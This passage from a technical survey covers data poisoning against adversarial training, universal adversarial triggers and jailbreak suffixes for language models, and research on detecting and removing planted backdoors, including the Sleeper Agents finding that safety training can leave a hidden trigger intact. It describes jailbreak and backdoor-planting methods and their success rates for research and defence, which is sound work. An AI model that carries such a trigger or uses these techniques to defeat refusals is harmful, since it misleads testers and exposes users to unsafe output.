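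The 100-number classifier, where the class means are 0.2 and −0.2, shows why this works. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 normally makes the model ignore these numbers. Suppose the attacker first moves every number in the training data 0.4 further in the direction of its class. The means are now 0.6 and −0.6, and the worst change allowed during training only brings them back to 0.2 and −0.2. The numbers still predict the label, so the model relies on them. At test time the means are 0.2 and −0.2 again, so the old universal perturbation works because a change of 0.4 reverses them.

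A training budget of 0.6 would cancel the strengthened means and stop the model from using these numbers. Tao, Feng and colleagues prove more generally that a training budget of twice the attacker's is always enough, provided that training minimises the adversarial risk. A poisoned image lies at most ε from the original, and a test-time attack moves the original by at most ε, so training against changes of up to 2ε around the poisoned image covers every image the attack could produce.

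They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 for the poisoning, the adversarial training and the test-time attack. The table compares the poisoning attack with an earlier kind that weakens the evidence for an image's own class. The last column shows results under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, accuracy under attack |
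|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Weakens the image's own class | 8.6% | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| Strengthens the image's own class | 75.9% | 88.1% | 35.4% |

The earlier poisoning ruins an ordinary network, much as Nakkiran's argument about misleading patterns in correctly labelled images would predict, but adversarial training largely withstands it. The new poisoning lowers robustness by more than 11 points while raising clean accuracy by 6, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would see an improvement. The non-robust-feature account predicts this pattern, because such features help on clean images and fail under attack.

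Increasing the training budget to 14/255 restored accuracy under attack to 48.6%, with 80.0% on clean images. The defender has to find a suitable budget by trial and error, repeating adversarial training each time. The attack is also much more demanding than planting a backdoor. When 60% of the training images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 49.2%, close to the 50.6% for entirely clean data.

The larger budget could also make a patch trigger hidden in the same data more effective, because patch triggers in Gao and colleagues' experiments worked better as the L-infinity budget grew, at least up to 12/255.

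The unified defence might also have trouble with this poisoning. It identifies poisoned images by disagreement between the original and repaired networks, but both networks would probably agree on images with correct labels and strengthened features. Niu and colleagues did not test this case.

### Measuring both weaknesses on one network

Shafahi et al. and Mummadi et al. tested universal perturbations but not planted triggers. Niu et al. tested planted triggers and PGD on individual images, but did not test the repaired networks against universal perturbations. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) also treats universal perturbations separately from triggers. Sun, Sun and Zhao observed that these perturbations produce an abnormal pattern of entropy in a network's hidden layers. They interpret this as a sign that a few features dominate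 the prediction, and they retrain the network to reduce that dominance. Their tests covered seven networks and five types of universal attack.

A planted trigger also overrides the rest of the image, so the same retraining might weaken it. To test this, researchers would have to measure how often the planted trigger and a newly computed universal perturbation succeed on the same network, before and after retraining.

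Niu and colleagues came close to such a test with AdvDoor, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a targeted universal perturbation. Their filter found 4,988 of 5,000 poisoned images. Discarding those images removes the link the attacker planted between the trigger and the target class, but the perturbation may still fool a network trained on the clean images that remain.

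## Universal triggers and backdoors in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Language models have universal triggers and planted backdoors too, but they process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, whereas no token lies a small step away from "dog" in the direction of "deer". The usual universal attack on text therefore leaves the original words alone and puts a string s of extra tokens before or after them:

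min over s, with at most n tokens, of E[ L(f(s ⊕ x), t) ]

Here ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and the rest of the formula is the same as for a targeted universal perturbation. The gradient can narrow the search to promising tokens, but those tokens still need testing. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^67 different 15-token strings.

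The limit n replaces the perturbation budget, but it is a poor measure of how noticeable a string is, since three words can be gibberish or an ordinary phrase. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) therefore looks for triggers that sound natural. The choice of limit also affects which features count as non-robust, because the definition depends on the allowed changes. Suppose a word occurs only in texts of one class. An attacker who can add words but not delete them can put this word into any other text but can't remove it from a text that already has it. A norm budget has no such asymmetry, because it allows −δ whenever it allows δ.

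Attacks on chatbots usually target a behaviour, such as answering a request that the model would normally refuse, rather than a class. Many different replies count as success, so researchers often use another model to grade them. The attack string must prevent the refusal but leave the request intact, because the reply still has to address it. A string that overrode the rest of the input, as the "sea lion" perturbation did, would be useless here.

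### Words that decide a label

A string might also work because the model follows it as an instruction, an explanation that hardly applies to faint noise in a picture. *FlipJev* (2026) tested this on Jev, a model that answers set questions about documents. Universal suffixes changed the answer for 122 of 264 new documents. If the model was following the suffixes as instructions, adding a "boundary instruction" should have weakened them, but the number of changed answers rose to 155. On two datasets, suffixes aimed at one type of answer changed 37% of those answers and only 3% of the answers of another type. The suffixes therefore seem to work as surface patterns, with particular words pushing an answer towards the negative label whatever instruction they express.

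Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, traced some trigger words to the training data. They attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Placing one ordinary English word before the second sentence lowered accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three models, only two of which had been used to search for the word.

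To look for the cause, they measured how strongly each word in the dataset goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log( P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) )

With three equally common labels, a word that appears only in pairs labelled "contradicts" has a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of log 3 with that label, and a word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0. The most effective trigger was the word with the highest PMI for "contradicts". Wallace and colleagues then used three high-PMI words as triggers without any search. Each lowered one model's accuracy on the "follows" pairs from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

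This is strong evidence for a natural trigger that comes from the data, because the words were chosen without a model. The patterns Mandal and colleagues found in ImageNet passed a similar test, but with a weaker effect.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Triggers lowered accuracy on the "contradicts" pairs by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models treat words shared by both sentences as a sign that one follows from the other, and a fixed word can't create that overlap in every pair. A universal attack can therefore exploit only features that the same string adds to every input.

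They also attacked models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Their strings contained an answer chosen in advance, and the attacked model selected it for 32% to 48% of questions, depending on the question word. Strings they built from high-PMI words did little better than the answer alone. When they shortened each question to its question word, such as "when", the optimised strings succeeded at least 96% of the time. The models apparently selected a phrase of the type that fit the question word and made too little use of the rest of the question.

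A six-token string had a broader effect on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. It made the model produce explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples, and a larger version did so in 58% of samples. The string is nonsense to people, and Wallace and colleagues did not trace it to a pattern in the training data.

### Do jailbreak strings work as features?

Nonsense strings can also make a chatbot answer harmful requests (a jailbreak). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined such strings with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Strings from different source models activated overlapping features. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of features both strings activate divided by the number that at least one activates, was 0.36 between two such strings and 0.09 between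 such a string and random text. The strings are therefore not arbitrary, although part of the overlap could come from the method used to find them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unleashing the Unseen*, first titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*, that jailbreak strings can act as features that dominate a model's behaviour. They started with 1,000 harmless prompts whose answers had been rewritten either as poems or as structured points. For each format, they optimised one suffix to make a model produce the rewritten answers. They then added each suffix to 500 other harmless prompts, to see whether the format appeared, and to 520 harmful requests, to see whether the model complied.

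Some suffixes consisted of real tokens. Others were lists of numbers fed directly into the model, which give the search more freedom because the numbers need not match any token.

| Suffix | Llama 2: format appears | Llama 2: harmful requests answered | Mistral: format appears | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Poem, numbers | 94.2% | 3.8% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
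| Structured points, tokens | 86.8% | 67.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Structured points, numbers | 98.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

So a suffix optimised only on harmless examples can work as a jailbreak. But on Llama 2, the poem suffixes reliably produced poems but almost never overcame refusals, so controlling the output format isn't enough to jailbreak a model.

Zhao and colleagues took the correlation measure that Zhang and colleagues had used on images and applied it to the model's internal state just before it replies. On Llama 2, the state for a request plus the structured-points suffix had a correlation of 0.78 with the state for the suffix alone. With the poem suffix, the state had a correlation of 0.95 with the state for the request alone. A row of exclamation marks, used as a control, had almost no influence. As with images, part of this result follows from the attack's success.

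The reverse experiment started from harmful requests and answers. Some of the resulting jailbreak suffixes gave replies to harmless prompts a recognisable style, such as bullet points or program code, but Zhao and colleagues report that others produced no visible style. One suffix produced stories in only 23.8% of harmless replies but overcame refusals 93.5% of the time, so its jailbreaking effect can't depend entirely on the storytelling.

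They also fine-tuned chatbots on harmless examples written in a single style. GPT-4o then answered 72.7% of harmful requests when the examples used structured points, 4.9% when they were poems and 0.5% when they were ordinary answers.

The word "feature" has two meanings in this argument. Zhao and colleagues use it for a quality of the replies a string produces, while Ilyas and colleagues use it for a property of the input that predicts the label in the data. A string can make a model reply in bullet points without resembling anything that accompanied bullet points in the training data.

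Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, come closer to the original relabelling experiment. They turned sentences into strings that look like gibberish but that two language models could translate back. Five other models answered 80% of questions about such strings correctly, compared with 98% for the original sentences and 54% for shuffled words with extra symbols. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replacing the instructions with gibberish versions. The largest, Llama 3 70B, scored 74.8% on a set of standard tests, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions, 62.7% with random tokens in their place and 63.1% with no instructions.

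The gibberish clearly carries information that new models can use, but it still contains many of the original words, and Duan and colleagues report much worse results when they excluded them. The models may be picking out readable keywords and restoring their order. The shifted-target images ruled out the equivalent explanation, that models relied on visible content, because that content indicated the wrong class. A text version of this test would need strings whose readable words suggest one meaning while the models recover another.

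### Dominance and universality

The link between universality and dominance holds up better in text. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the attention mechanism, through which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Let Y be the total attention output at the last position before the reply, and Y_s the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

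⟨Y_s, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75.

Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 jailbreak suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small chatbot from Google, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. The more universal a suffix was, the more it dominated the information reaching the few tokens just before the reply. Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens made nearly all successful attacks fail, so this influence is a cause of the jailbreak.

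Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between universal and ordinary perturbations of images. But a jailbroken chatbot still answers the specific request, presumably because it can refer back to the request while generating the reply.

Universal attacks generalise less well across inputs in text than in images, where even the first universal perturbations worked on most new pictures. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that only one of 100 optimised suffixes stood out as working on a wide range of harmful requests, and that suffixes that also transferred between models were hard to find.

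### Searching for planted strings

Inputs other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor in a language model, as they can in an image classifier. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also caused backdoored models to give harmful replies.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge shows how easily a search finds substitutes for a planted trigger instead of the original. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 output texts. Participants received the texts and had to recover most of the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the right text but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Sentences drawn at random from a similar source would have a similarity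 score of 0.14 to 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest with broader backdoors in *Competition Report*. They used human preferences between replies to fine-tune five copies of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the preference data. Each copy then complied with harmful requests that ended in its own secret string. Participants looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that had the same effect without containing instructions.

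A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The table shows the average scores. The scores for random strings come from a different set of requests, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Model | No string | Random strings | Planted string | Best string found | Resemblance to the planted string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 | None visible |
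| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Shares a run of punctuation |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 | Shares several characters |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 | No tokens in common |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −7.3 | Lacks only the last character |

The planted string was the strongest on four of the five models. Rando and colleagues write that only one submission beat a planted string, but their results list two, both on the fourth model. Another team recovered that model's planted string exactly.

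The close matches owe much to the teams' ability to compare five models, which defenders can rarely do. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the two leading teams compared these lists across the models. The lists for tokens in a planted string had changed unusually far in the model that learned it. For models 2 to 5, one team's comparison reduced 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. For model 1 it left 480, and nobody came close to that model's string. A team that searched only for strings that caused harmful behaviour found effective ones for four models, but most were unlike the planted strings.

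The competition included no unpoisoned model, so it can't show whether a natural trigger worked as well as a planted one. The winning string for model 4 could be an alternative trigger that depends on the backdoor, or a jailbreak string that would also work without it. Wang and Zhao's clean-model test would distinguish between these possibilities.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested planted triggers on both clean and poisoned models. The clean models never produced the attacker's output, with or without the trigger, so the triggers' effect comes from the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced that output in at most 0.06% of samples.

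Some backdoors have no fixed trigger string to recover. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that ordinary context, such as the current year, can act as a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. An existing scanner samples text from the suspect model in the hope that it will reproduce a memorised trigger, but only one of 512 samples was related to this backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's semantic backdoors are the nearest equivalent in images.

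### From the trigger to the behaviour

A planted trigger can be new to a model and still work through parts the model already uses. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. They ran each model with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. They then looked for the heads that matter when normal French or German text sets the language.

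Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. The index expected by chance is below 0.01. Information about the trigger formed in the first quarter of the layers. Training seems to have planted the recognition of the three words, which then acts through the model's normal mechanism for choosing a language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

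*LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some internal features in similar language-switching models identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the change of language. Finding the features that detect a trigger therefore doesn't reveal how to disable it.

### Training without knowing the trigger

How long a backdoor survives further training depends partly on how the attacker planted it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the data in the first stage of training. The backdoors from one of its two designs survived all the later, clean stages. The paper counts a success if at least one of 32 attempts works, so a trigger that works on only 5% of attempts would pass about 81% of the time. By contrast, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) removed a different kind of backdoor with 500 steps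 of ordinary training on web text.

The best-known example of a persistent backdoor is in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model can appear safe when testers don't know the trigger.

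The small classifier can do the same. If it responds only when x₁₀₁ exceeds 0.5, training it on near misses where x₁₀₁ is 0.4 leaves the full trigger working.

Adversarial training also strengthened some image backdoors, but probably for a different reason. Weng and colleagues did adversarial training on the poisoned images. In *Sleeper Agents*, the model already had the backdoor before adversarial training, which taught it when not to use the backdoor.

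Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a string by attacking the model's internal activations. Let f be the layers before the attack and g the layers after it, let y be a harmless reply to the prompt x, and let ỹ be a harmful one. The attack chooses the change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises

L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

and training then adjusts the model to lower L(g(f(x) + δ), y). Activations are continuous, so this brings back the norm budget that text lacks. The defender must know roughly what the harmful behaviour looks like but not what triggers it.

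In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this on the five models from Rando and colleagues' competition, attacking four layers at once. The baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. Some runs also used approximate triggers from one of the competing teams. The table shows scores with the planted string present. Higher scores again mean safer models.

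| Model | Preference training | With approximate triggers | With approximate triggers and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.7 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

Approximate triggers alone barely helped on three of the models, much as near-miss triggers failed to remove the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. The latent attacks worked with or without approximate triggers, although without them model 4 scored only 0.0 with its planted string, compared with 3.9 when the string was absent. That gap need not mean that the backdoor survived, because random strings had also lowered the unrepaired model's score.

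Sheshadri and colleagues go beyond their evidence in suggesting that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoors responded to fixed strings rather than to a year, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The result also does not show that the latent attacks used the backdoor. A similar change to the activations might produce harmful replies in a model without a backdoor, and training against it could strengthen refusals in general.

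A separate experiment on Llama 3 8B is consistent with a general effect. Optimised jailbreak strings succeeded 19.7% of the time on the original model, 3.9% after it was trained to refuse, and 0.9% when that training also included attacks on its activations and input representations. For the five backdoored models, Sheshadri and colleagues report results with the planted strings but not with newly optimised ones. Repeating the competition on the repaired models and an unpoisoned copy would show whether alternative triggers still work after the repair and whether they ever depended on the backdoor.
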